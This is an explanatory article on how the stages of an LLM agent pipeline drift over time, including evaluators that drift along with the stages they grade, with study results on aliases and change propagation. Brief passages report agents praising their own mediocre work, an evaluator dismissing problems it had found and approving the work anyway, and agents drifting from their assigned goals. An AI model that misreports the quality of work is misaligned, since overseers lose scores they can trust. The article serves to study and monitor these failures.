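# How the planner, executor and evaluator of an LLM agent pipeline can drift together

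## How a planning, tool-use, synthesis and evaluation pipeline works

An LLM agent pipeline is a chain of calls to a large language model (LLM) and to tools such as web search, in which each stage uses the output of earlier stages. In a common design, a planner breaks up the task, an executor carries out the steps with tools, a synthesiser writes the final output, and an evaluator grades it. Companies use such pipelines to write research reports, run chat assistants and build software. Google, for example, launched its Deep Research agent in December 2025 and described it as able to plan, execute and synthesise results for multi-step research tasks.

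Any of these stages can drift, meaning it comes to respond differently to the same inputs. The evaluator, usually a language model as well, can drift along with the stages it grades, and its scores may then stop being a good guide to quality. Whether that happens depends a good deal on how the stages connect.

### Model calls, tools and the harness

In a model call, a program sends the model a text, called the prompt, and the model returns a text. The prompt contains all the task-specific information the model has: standing instructions, the task itself, documents and results from earlier steps. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that the model draws its output at random, piece by piece, so the same prompt can produce different answers. It also notes that the model's parameters stay fixed during use, so nothing carries over from one conversation to the next unless a program feeds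 it back in. The executor can therefore use the plan only if a program includes it in the executor's prompt.

A model on its own only produces text, so it cannot search the web or query a database. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a workaround in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured request such as "get_weather" with the argument "Paris". The application's own code runs the request. The application then sends the result back to the model in a second call. The model returns either a final answer or more tool calls. The tool descriptions are part of the prompt, so rewording one changes the prompt of every call that lists that tool.

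The harness is everything around the model that makes the pipeline work. For example, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness broadly as all the code and configuration other than the model, including the prompts, the tools, the control flow and the settings that determine which model handles which subtask. Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also controls where the system stores its state, when checks run and when a run may stop. An evaluator's "retry" verdict therefore has no effect until harness code acts on it.

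Some authors use "agent" only for systems in which the model chooses the next action, and "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has fixed the sequence. Many pipelines combine the two, with the programmer fixing the order of the stages and the model choosing the tool calls inside the executor.

### Model aliases

The harness code names the model to call, either as a pinned version or as an alias that the provider can point to a new version without any change to the user's code. Google switches the model behind "gemini-flash-latest" at every new release in that line, after two weeks' notice by email. It did this on January 21 and May 19, 2026, according to its release notes. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new versions behind "chat-latest" in June, August and October 2026, each time with advice to use other models in production.

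You can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed version. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for a dated version, but "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version that will never point to anything else.

Pinning helps but does not prevent every change. Anthropic warns that the software that serves a model, such as the request router and the safety classifiers, can change under the same model name, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Retirement is a bigger problem because the model itself can be replaced. Google's model list gives "gemini-3.5-flash" as its example of a stable name, the kind it recommends for most production use. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically routed requests for that name to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a team that followed the advice and left its code alone now has a different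 model.

### What each stage receives and passes on

Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, a framework for measuring how changes travel through pipelines, describe each stage as a random function:

$$y_i \sim f_i(y_a, y_b, \ldots)$$

In this simplified notation, $y_i$ is the output of stage $i$, and $y_a, y_b, \ldots$ are the outputs of the stages that feed it. The sign $\sim$ means that $y_i$ is drawn at random, with $f_i$ setting the probability of each possible output for given inputs. A stage's output today may differ from its output last month because of chance, different input from upstream, or a change in $f_i$ itself, and the output alone is not enough to tell which.

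The planner receives the request and returns a plan. In *EvoMAS* (2026), a system that builds its workflow as it runs, the plan is an ordered list of subtasks, each marked pending, completed or failed. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic built a planner for software projects that expanded one sentence about a retro game maker into a specification with 16 features. He kept fine technical detail out of the plan because he worried that a mistake there would carry through into the code. Plans can also contain values that no model reads. Nilayam and Nayak distinguish "routing fields", which ordinary code uses to choose the next branch, from "context fields", which go into a later prompt. Changing a routing field can send the request down another path, while rewording a context field may have little or no effect on the next model.

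The executor receives a subtask and a list of tools, and passes on what it found or did. The synthesiser receives the plan and the collected material, and writes the answer. In one of Nilayam and Nayak's worked examples, this stage is the "composer", which takes the planner's output and the retrieved fragments and returns a response with a list of references. A synthesiser without search tools depends entirely on what the executor passed on.

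Evaluators differ most in what they receive. The judge in *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, receives the task's input files, a scoring rubric and the finished result. Rajasekaran's evaluator had the running application and a browser tool to click through it as a user would.

The difference matters because a finished text can be coherent and wrong. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a production pipeline whose first step matched a client to a near-duplicate record. The next step fetched the wrong profile, a later one applied risk rules to it, and every step passed its own checks. The fault took several days to find. An evaluator that read only the final output would have had little evidence of the error. Pandey doesn't name the system or give an error rate, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often.

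The four roles do not have to be four separate calls. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026) compared a single GPT-4o agent that planned, executed and kept its own memory with a version that split those jobs three ways. With few irrelevant tools available, the single agent scored higher on all five quality measures, though some of the differences were very small (4.77 against 4.63 out of 10 for planning). As the number of distracting tools rose from 6 to 25, the single agent's running time more than tripled, while the split version's rose by 38%. GPT-4o is an old model and each configuration had only 15 tasks, so the exact trade-off may not hold for current systems.

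Rajasekaran found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, and that it was much easier to tune a separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make the generator critical of itself. His evaluator needed that tuning because in early runs it identified real problems, then found reasons to dismiss them and approved the work.

### The evaluator's two jobs

An evaluator inside the loop can determine what happens to the current request. In EvoMAS, it returns "success", "fail" or "refine", along with a confidence score and written feedback. Rajasekaran's first version set a hard threshold for each criterion and sent back any work that missed one, with a list of faults. The evaluator in *TemplateCraft* (2026), a system that generates visual templates, also identifies the earliest stage that needs to change. The planner then revises that stage's instructions, and the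 harness reruns everything after it.

An evaluator can also score requests for a dashboard that tracks the system over time. Pandey recommends scoring every live request, or a sample of them, and setting thresholds that can trigger an alert, block a software release or flag requests for human review. These scores usually come too late to help the request being scored.

The evaluator's two jobs, gating reports and scoring them for a dashboard, go wrong in different ways. A gate that is too lenient lets bad reports through, and one that is too strict wastes money on retries. A dashboard evaluator that becomes more lenient raises the scores people use to judge the reports without changing the reports themselves. Teams can give the two jobs to different models, but writing one grading prompt and using it for both is less work.

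### A running example

A hypothetical market-research agent answers clients' questions with short reports. It has a planner, an executor, a synthesiser and an evaluator, each with its own prompt, and all four call the same model alias. Each draft must pass the evaluator before the client receives it. The evaluator also uses the same prompt to score a sample of first drafts for the team's dashboard. It scores first drafts because finished reports have already passed the evaluator and would mostly pass again. The team monitors only the share of sampled drafts that pass, which the dashboard shows.

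An oat milk company asks who its competitors would be in Portugal and whether demand there is growing. The harness puts the question into the planner's prompt, and the planner returns a list of subtasks: name the main sellers, find sales estimates for recent years, and look for firms about to enter the market. The harness passes these to the executor one at a time.

To find the sales estimates, the executor's model returns a search call. The harness runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt. The model then requests a page from a trade association and uses it to write a note with a growth figure, a link and a caveat that the figure covers all plant-based milks, not just oat milk. The synthesiser receives the question, the plan and all the notes, and writes a draft.

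The evaluator receives the question, a rubric and the draft, but not the trade association's page. Under the rubric, a report should answer the question, give a source for every figure and read clearly. Suppose the draft gives one seller's market share without a source. The evaluator returns "retry" with a comment, the harness passes the comment to the synthesiser, and the second draft passes and goes to the client. If the first draft was in the dashboard sample, it counts as a fail there.

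If the pipeline had dropped the caveat about plant-based milks, the evaluator could not have detected the omission from its prompt. The draft would still have had a growth figure with a link beside it.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about this agent, and about real pipelines built like it, comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Stages change. Over weeks or months, at least one stage comes to respond differently to the same inputs, by more than its ordinary variation from run to run.
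2. Changes spread. When one stage's output changes, later stages that work from it produce something different too.
3. Stages change together. Several stages, the evaluator among them, change at the same time and from a shared cause, such as a new model behind the alias.
4. The score need not fall. When quality drops, an evaluator that has changed as well, or that was blind to the fault from the start, may pass the work as often as before.

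A pipeline's output can get worse without the evaluator's score falling, so people who rely on that score can miss the failure.

Premises 1 and 2 need separate evidence. Premise 1 is about the function $f_i$ and premise 2 is about the inputs that reach it, so a measurement that supports one may be irrelevant to the other. The conclusion is only about what can happen, not how often it happens.

Any of the four premises can fail in a particular pipeline. Premise 1 fails while the model, the serving software and the harness all stay the same. Premise 2 fails where a later stage corrects or ignores the change. For example, a synthesiser that always rewrites the notes in its own style will remove a change in the executor's style. Premise 3 fails if the team pins the evaluator to a fixed version or buys it from another provider with a different release schedule. Premise 4 fails if the new evaluator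 is stricter than the old one or checks the facts itself.

The conclusion can hold without all four premises. Suppose the market-research team pins its evaluator, so that premise 3 is false, and the executor then stops writing down caveats. The unchanged evaluator still passes the oat-milk report because it never had the trade association's page.

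## What counts as drift, and how often it happens

The oat-milk report could be worse in December than in June for several reasons, and only some of them are drift. The distinction matters for premise 1, which is about drift alone, and for repairs, since pinning a model doesn't help if clients have started asking harder questions.

### A definition

Take one stage $i$ of a pipeline, and let $x$ stand for everything it receives from the client or from earlier stages. Write $f_{i,t}(x)$ for the distribution of its outputs at date $t$. The stage has drifted between dates $s$ and $t$ if, for at least some of the inputs it handles,

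$$f_{i,s}(x) \neq f_{i,t}(x)$$

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, apply the same test to models served through an API. They consider a model unchanged only if its responses have the same distribution for every prompt. They deliberately ignore the cause of a change, because any systematic difference can break an application that depends on the model.

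Taken literally, the test is too strict, since moving a model to different hardware can shift its probabilities slightly. A team has to decide how large a difference it cares about. Under this definition, a stage that improves has also drifted.

### Errors, noise and changed requests

A single bad report can occur without drift. If the synthesiser has always left out a source in one draft out of fifty, the December client may have received one of those drafts.

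Run-to-run noise comes partly from the random choice of words and partly from the servers. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the probabilities it gave for the next token. These fluctuated around a steady average, whereas a fully deterministic server would have returned the same values each time. The likely causes are other customers' requests in the same batch and requests landing on different machines.

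*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a null test to find the noise floor. The test measures the difference between two independent samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Kaplan also argues that a report of "no change" means little unless it states how large a change the test could have missed.

Counting changed answers is a tempting shortcut, but it fails when outputs are random. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying LLM systems safely, defines drift between consecutive versions of a system as the share of requests on which they choose different outcomes:

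$$D = P\big(g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a request picked at random, and $g_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $g_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the two versions' outcomes for it, such as answering or passing the case to a human. This measure works if each version always produces the same outcome for a given request. But suppose the market-research planner includes a subtask on new entrants in 60% of its plans for the oat-milk question. Two plans from the same unchanged planner then differ on whether they include it 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If a new model raises the rate to 70%, an old plan and a new plan differ 46% of the time, so the measured disagreement falls even though the planner has drifted. Running the request many times at each date and comparing how often the subtask appears avoids the problem.

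A change in the requests is separate from drift in the stages. If clients move from asking about Britain to asking about small markets with few published figures, the reports get worse even though every stage behaves as before. Some authors still count this as drift. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of failures in AI monitoring, puts shifts in the incoming requests under "model drift", along with the loss of quality that comes with very long prompts. That grouping suits an operator who only wants to know that something has gone wrong, but it is less useful for finding the cause, because a test on fixed inputs would show no change when only the requests have shifted.

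Inside a pipeline, the same event can be drift for one stage and a changed request for the next. When the executor stops writing down caveats, it has drifted, but the synthesiser has only received different notes.

### Goal drift within one run

Many papers on agents use "drift" in a different sense, to mean that an agent loses track of its task as a run goes on. *Technical Report* (2025), an early evaluation of this "goal drift", defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time, and reports some drift in every agent tested. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal. In one of its examples, an agent finds the actress it needs with its first search, then runs three more searches on the same film. In another, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that were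 already good enough.

Newer models resist goal drift better than older ones, though not in every condition. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit from a simulated stock portfolio, while messages in the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept investing for profit, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini run the first 30 steps, during which it drifted, and had other models take over for the next ten. Several models that had been steady on their own continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to the original goal across all the stock-trading tests.

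All of this can happen without the model changing between dates, because the agent's context grows during the run and so each step has a different input. An agent that loses its goal in 5% of runs in both June and December has a problem with goal drift, but it has not drifted in the sense that matters for premise 1. A rise to 15% on the same tasks by December would count as drift in that sense.

### Where drift comes from

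| Source | Who makes the change | Does pinning the model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights behind an alias | Model provider | Yes, until the version retires |
| Serving software | Provider or hosting company | No |
| Prompt edits | The team, or the provider for its own hidden instructions | No |
| Harness changes | The team, or the harness's vendor | No |
| Accumulated memory | Nobody in particular, since it grows with use | No |
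| Changed tools | The tool's owner | No |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traced the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the nine providers it examined, only two published a central list of which dated version each alias currently points to. The paper also lists changes that don't alter a model's weights, the parameters set by training. These include new safety classifiers, different routing between models, and tighter limits on computation per request.

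Serving software alone can degrade a model's responses. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's account of a faulty software rollout that made some of Opus 4.1's responses worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

Changes in what the executor's tools return count as drift in the executor, because its input is the subtask and its searches happen inside the stage. This includes a new ranking of search results and a new edition of the trade association's sales figures, even though the executor is right to report the new number. To exclude these changes, a team has to replay stored search results instead of running new searches.

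### Three hard cases

If the planner's new model writes better plans but in a different format, the planner has still drifted. Whether this does harm depends on whether a model or ordinary code reads the plan next, since code may fail on a good plan in an unexpected format.

It is simpler to call every such change drift and ask about harm separately. *RADE* treats its own statistic this way, using it to identify requests that need inspection rather than to count failures. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a proposal for managing model updates, instead reserves "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can violate an application's expectations. Under that definition, the same change could be drift for one customer and not for another, and nobody could say whether a stage had drifted without first listing everything that depends on it.

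A stage can also drift when its model is pinned but its memory grows. Say the market-research executor keeps notes on which websites proved useful and reads them before each new task. After six months it searches differently, though its model is the same. The notes are part of the model's prompt, so the model's input has changed and the model has not drifted. But the stage has drifted, because its input is still just the subtask. The notes belong to the stage, since they persist between requests and no earlier stage sent them. The team can check this by restoring the notes from six months earlier and running the same subtask. If the old behaviour returns, the notes caused the change.

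Menon and colleagues make this kind of drift plausible by showing that a fixed model can behave differently because of what earlier steps left in its context. In another test, they changed an agent's instructions partway through a run but left its earlier messages in place. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode off, consistently failed to adopt the new goal, so old context can also weaken the effect of a prompt edit. But their runs lasted a few dozen steps, and a memory that a team curates over months could have quite different effects.

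In the third case, the model changes but its answers do not, at least at first. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned through a problem before answering, its answers on his tests looked the same as those of a model trained on good advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share rose. The reasoning setting is part of the stage, so on those tests the stage had drifted with reasoning off but had not measurably drifted with it on. A team that turned reasoning off to save money would see the answers get worse at the same time and would probably blame the setting rather than the training.

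### What happens when the model changes

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how results change for a customer who moves from one model version to the next. They tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public test questions covering graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA), olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH hard) and instruction following (IFBench). Between July 30 and August 13, 2026, they asked each model every question 50 times, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a significance test corrected for the number of questions.

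| Migration | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
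| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Reliable gains and reliable losses occur together in all nine rows. In the six where the average rose, results got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. On IFBench, for example, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 improved results on 34 prompts and worsened them on 25, but the average showed only a gain of 1.9 points. Noise doesn't explain this. Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels on the answers 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time, and in at least 95% of the shuffles no question came out as reliably changed.

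The IFBench results also contain a real example of the format problem. The benchmark has a strict score and a loose one, which differ only in how much variation in surface formatting they allow. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Nearly all of the apparent decline was therefore in exact formatting, which would matter a great deal if a program parsed the output but very little if a person read it.

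Comparing a single answer per question before and after would have missed more than half of these losses. Xu and Wu also picked one answer at random per question from each model. Across the nine rows, these single answers went from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable losses, and from wrong to right in ten.

The percentages are not reliable estimates for ordinary work, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models succeed on some attempts and fail on others. They rejected benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, where few questions produced such mixed results. The percentages would probably be smaller in a pipeline that handles mostly easy requests. The questions were also single requests to one company's models, not steps in a pipeline. Still, the results are fairly strong evidence that replacing a stage's model makes the stage drift, even when the new model is better on average.

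Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published a similar finding in a well-known 2023 paper. They compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, these versions were explicitly different, so the paper doesn't prove that models change silently, though people often cite it for that. It also includes an early measurement of the noise floor. By Kaplan's summary, the same version gave different answers on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

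### How often models change without notice

Xu and Wu chose when to switch models, so their study does not show how often providers switch them unannounced. To detect changes in live services, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints in 2025, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Every hour they sent a one-letter prompt and compared the probabilities for the first token of the reply with those from the previous day. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero across 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nebius, another host, would not discuss particular cases but told the researchers that it makes changes regularly.

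A second study found a higher rate. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) tracked 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints for 23 days. They used prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two replies, so even a slight change to the model makes one reply clearly more likely. Eight endpoints changed and did not change back. One of those changes matches an entry in the public changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

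Both methods are very sensitive, so their counts are a limited guide to changes in quality. The 2025 method can detect a single step of extra training, and one of its 37 detections was probably just a superficial change in how the service splits text into pieces. But the researchers set a high threshold for reporting a change in live services, so they will have missed some small ones. In the 2025 study, 34 of the 37 changes were to open-weight models, which any company can download and serve. A pipeline built on a large developer's own pinned model may be affected by far fewer changes.

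A model's behaviour can change under an alias, a name whose underlying model can be updated. Kaplan cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The best-documented negative result comes from LiveNerf, an open-source project that tests the common complaint that companies quietly weaken their models after launch. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports daily tests that began about two and a half days after Anthropic released the model. About 97% of the 2,336 questions NinjaHawk screened were unusable because Opus 5.5 got them either always right or always wrong. He ran the remaining 78 every day with the same prompts and harness version. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the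 next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. Neither later figure met the threshold he had set in advance for declaring a change.

The test could have missed sizeable changes in accuracy. The smallest effect it could detect was about 6.6 points per ten-day window, or roughly five more wrong answers a day out of 78. Only one of the nine average changes in Xu and Wu's table is that large, though all nine are between models with different names. This comparison is rough because the questions differ, but NinjaHawk's own check also suggests that the test could miss a change of model. When he swapped in the older Opus 5 for a shorter trial, accuracy fell by 3.8 points with a standard error of 6.3, which is too uncertain to tell the two models apart. Gains on some questions could also have cancelled losses on others.

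Answer length provides a separate check for hidden cuts in the model's reasoning effort. When NinjaHawk deliberately lowered that effort by one level, output shrank by 26% and accuracy fell by 4.2 points, though the accuracy estimate is uncertain. In the daily runs, median output stayed between 588 and 606 tokens (pieces of text), so a large hidden cut is unlikely.

LiveNerf also looked for change where it was especially unlikely. The study covered only 30 days, and according to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic has documented its model names as fixed versions since the Claude 4.6 generation. The market-research team's models are more likely to change, because all its stages call an alias. These studies also measured only models, not how often teams edit their prompts or how fast a search tool's results change, so the rate at which whole stages drift is unknown and probably higher than the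 rate for models alone.

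## How a change in one stage reaches the next

If the market-research agent's executor starts writing shorter notes, the synthesiser may write a different report or much the same one. Premise 2 depends on how often each happens. The most detailed measurements come from QUIVER, the framework in which Nilayam and Nayak describe each stage as a random function. They recorded the intermediate outputs of two business chat assistants and one public question-answering pipeline, then compared runs of the same request. The runs differed slightly even with the models' randomness set to its minimum, and the researchers measured how much those differences affected later stages.

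### Distance between two outputs

QUIVER uses a different distance for each type of field, because the same comparison won't work for a plan, a list of search results and a paragraph. For example, if a planner's decision flips from "search" to "answer", only one word has changed, but the pipeline will do something else.

| Type of field | Distance between two values |
|---|---|
| Category or yes/no value | 0 if they match, 1 if they differ |
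| Set, such as retrieved documents | 1 minus the share of all distinct items that appear in both |
| Ordered list | Number of edits that turn one into the other, scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Number | Difference divided by the larger of the two |
| Text | 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) |

For example, two searches that return 20 passages each and share 15 of them have 25 distinct passages between them. The distance is 1 − 15/25, or 0.4.

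The distance between two outputs is a weighted average of the distances between their corresponding fields. Nilayam and Nayak suggest giving routing fields double weight and ignoring fields that exist only for logging, since no later stage reads those. But in their experiments, they weighted all fields equally.

### Gain, and the chance that a change passes at all

Suppose two runs of the executor produce notes that differ by 0.2, and the resulting reports differ by 0.1. The gain for that pair of runs is 0.5. The gain of a connection is the average of this ratio over many pairs:

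$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_j}{d_i}\right]$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between two outputs of the earlier stage $i$, and $d_j$ is the distance between the matching outputs of the later stage $j$. The average leaves out pairs whose earlier outputs differ by 0.01 or less, because dividing by a distance near zero produces huge ratios. A connection amplifies changes if its gain is above 1 and dampens them if its gain is below 1.

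Ideally, the later stage's other inputs would be identical in both runs. In recorded runs they often differ, so Nilayam and Nayak use regression to separate each input's effect. They acknowledge that the results can still be wrong when several inputs share an unrecorded cause.

Gain measures the size of a change but not how often one gets through. For that, QUIVER has a second measure:

$$\lambda_{ij} = p_{\text{changed}} - p_{\text{same}}$$

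Here $p_{\text{changed}}$ is how often the later outputs differ when the earlier ones differ, and $p_{\text{same}}$ is how often the later outputs differ when the earlier ones match.

If reports differ in 90% of pairs when the notes differ, and in 30% of pairs when the notes are the same, then $\lambda$ is 0.6.

### Results from three pipelines

System P, one of the business assistants, starts with a rewriter, which turns the user's message into search queries, and a classifier, which labels the message. A discovery stage retrieves documents, a planner decides what to do next, and a composer writes the reply. Nilayam and Nayak ran each of 500 requests three times, which gave 1,500 pairs of runs.

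| Connection in System P | Mean gain | Median gain | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter → discovery | 1.128 | 0.650 | 0.994 |
| Rewriter → planner | 0.297 | 0.141 | 0.27 |
| Classifier → planner | 0.857 | 0.327 | 0.041 |
| Discovery → planner | 0.295 | 0.230 | 0.27 |
| Discovery → composer | 0.313 | 0.088 | 0.04 |
| Planner → composer | 1.069 | 0.537 | 0.14 |

On average, two connections amplify changes and four shrink them. But even the two that amplify on average shrink most changes. Between 52% and 65% of their pairs had a ratio below 1, while 12% to 23% had a ratio above 1.5, with a maximum of about 7. Search accounts for some of the large ratios, because changing a single word in a query sometimes brought back quite different documents. A team that tested a handful of requests could easily see only changes that shrank and conclude that its pipeline was stable.

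The planner's output differed in 943 of the 1,500 pairs, so a change in the classifier's labels had limited room to make a difference more likely. The low $\lambda$ between the classifier and the planner therefore doesn't mean that the planner seldom changes.

System Q, the other assistant, sends each request to a fast and a slow language model at the same time. The slower route then runs a company search, a reranker that reorders the results, and a generator that writes the answer. Nilayam and Nayak report that most of the connections they measured in System Q amplify changes. From the fast model, the gain is 3.6 to the search, 9.0 to the reranker and 3.0 to the generator. The last step, from reranker to generator, is the exception, with a gain of 0.34.

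The public pipeline answers questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one article. It writes a query, retrieves passages, writes a second query, retrieves again and answers. Changes grow between the early stages, with a gain of 1.4 from the first query to the first retrieval and 3.2 from the first query to the second. They shrink between the last retrieval and the answer, where the gain is 0.28, probably because the answers are short facts that a model can often find in more than one set of passages. Changes may shrink much less when a synthesiser writes a long report.

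### Multiplying gains along a path

If one connection doubles a change and the next halves it, the change should come out the same size as it went in. More generally, the gain along a path should be the product of the gains of its connections. In System P, take a change of 0.10 in the rewriter's output and follow it through discovery and the planner to the composer:

$$0.10 \times 1.128 \times 0.295 \times 1.069 \approx 0.036$$

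The gain for the whole path is therefore 0.356. Nilayam and Nayak also measured the rewriter's effect on the composer directly and got 0.366. For the path from the classifier through the planner, the product is 0.916 and the measured value is 0.879.

This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rewriter also reaches the composer by two shorter paths, with products of 0.317 and 0.353, and the measurement can't show which path carried the change. The three products also don't add up to the measured effect, since their sum is about 1.03. One likely reason is that each gain comes from runs in which the other inputs were also changing.

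Nilayam and Nayak report this check only for System P, but their published gains allow a similar one for the other two pipelines, where multiplying the gains gives poor estimates. Along the HotpotQA chain, the product of the gains from first query to answer is 1.369 × 0.823 × 1.049 × 0.282, or 0.33, while the measured gain is 1.19. Paths that skip some of the steps give products of up to 2.25. In System Q, the product of the gains from the fast model through the search to the reranker is 14.9, while the measured gain is 9.0. Multiplying gains is therefore at best a rough way to find risky paths, and a team that needs the end-to-end effect should measure it directly.

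### Why a large gain can mislead

A later stage that varies on its own can seem to amplify earlier changes that don't affect it. In the HotpotQA pipeline, the second query differed between runs by 0.280 on average even when the first query had barely changed. If two first queries differ by 0.05 and the second queries differ by their usual 0.28, the gain (the ratio of the two differences) is 5.6, although the first query may have had no influence. The average difference between second queries over all pairs was only slightly higher, at 0.312, so most of the reported gain of 3.2 is probably noise. The first retrieval, by contrast, never changed when the first query stayed the same, so its gain of 1.4 reflects the query.

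The same problem may affect System Q's gain of 9.0. Its reranker had the highest noise floor of any stage (0.538), and the recorded traffic contained no pairs suitable for separating that noise from the effect of earlier stages. The fast model's outputs differed by 0.180 on average, so the ratio of the two averages is only about 3.

Except in some text comparisons, distances also can't exceed 1, so a change of 0.5 can double only once. A gain estimated from small differences will therefore overstate what happens to large ones. This limit also makes gain a poor guide to how changes build up over many steps, since a report can keep getting worse after it has become almost completely different from the original.

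The most important limit is that distance does not measure quality. When System Q's team removed the noisy reranker, the answers got better and varied less, so much of the variation that had reached the generator was not improving them. A serious loss can also produce only a small distance. If the executor drops the caveat that its growth figure covers all plant-based milks, the notes with and without the caveat will probably have similar embeddings, but only the note with it supports a correct report about oat milk.

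QUIVER is fairly good evidence that a change in one stage alters what later stages produce, which is all Premise 2 requires. It is much weaker evidence about how much damage the change does.

### When the pipeline takes a different route

Gain is also a poor description of what happens when ordinary code reads an output and chooses a branch. Below some point the change has no effect, and above it the pipeline calls different tools or repeats a search. QUIVER defines the threshold for stage $i$ as the smallest change in its output that comes with a change of route:

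$$\beta_i = \inf\{d_i : \text{the route changes}\}$$

To test this in System P, Nilayam and Nayak replaced the rewriter's prompt with other versions. The pipeline took a different route in 37.5% of pairs of runs, compared with 12.9% when they made no deliberate change. Some stage ran a different number of times in 9.5% of pairs, up from 3.3%.

The first comparison exaggerates the effect on ordinary traffic. The researchers ran the swaps on 115 requests chosen because the pipeline was already close to taking another route. The prompt versions were also quite different, with an average distance of about 0.7 between their outputs. The researchers estimate that the rewriter's threshold is about 0.25, but they ran few tests below 0.4, so the true value could be lower.

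Near the threshold, a rewriter change of about 0.23 grew to 0.37 in the retrieved documents, then shrank to about 0.01 in the planner's output. By the gain measure, the planner had almost eliminated the change, but the remaining difference included a flip in a routing field, so the pipeline took another route. A connection that absorbs changes on average can therefore still let through a small change that alters what the pipeline does.

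Two changes can also alter the route about as often as each other for different reasons. Flipping the classifier's label for message type changed the route in 36.5% of pairs, almost the same as the rewriter swap, but by changing the planner's prompt directly. Flipping the label that controls web search had the largest effect of the three, at 75.9%, because it switched on a whole stage. The HotpotQA pipeline has no branches, so its route never changed.

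### Prompt edits that break a format

Code can also fail when the expected fields are missing or in the wrong place. Editing a prompt for clarity or length can change the structure of the output, though teams often assume it won't. Zhu tested this in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, using tasks whose answers had to have three sections. Judges marked 8 of 48 cases as breaking the format when the prompt stated it, and 34 of 48 when the prompt only implied it. The average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10.

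Some of the other edits preserved the format better than the original prompt did. The sample is small, and the 48 cases are not independent because two judge models scored each provider's outputs. The scores also depend heavily on the judges' own prompt. In one set of eight outputs, revising that prompt reduced the number judged to have a broken format from eight to zero. A parser that checks the structure would provide better evidence than a language model's judgment.

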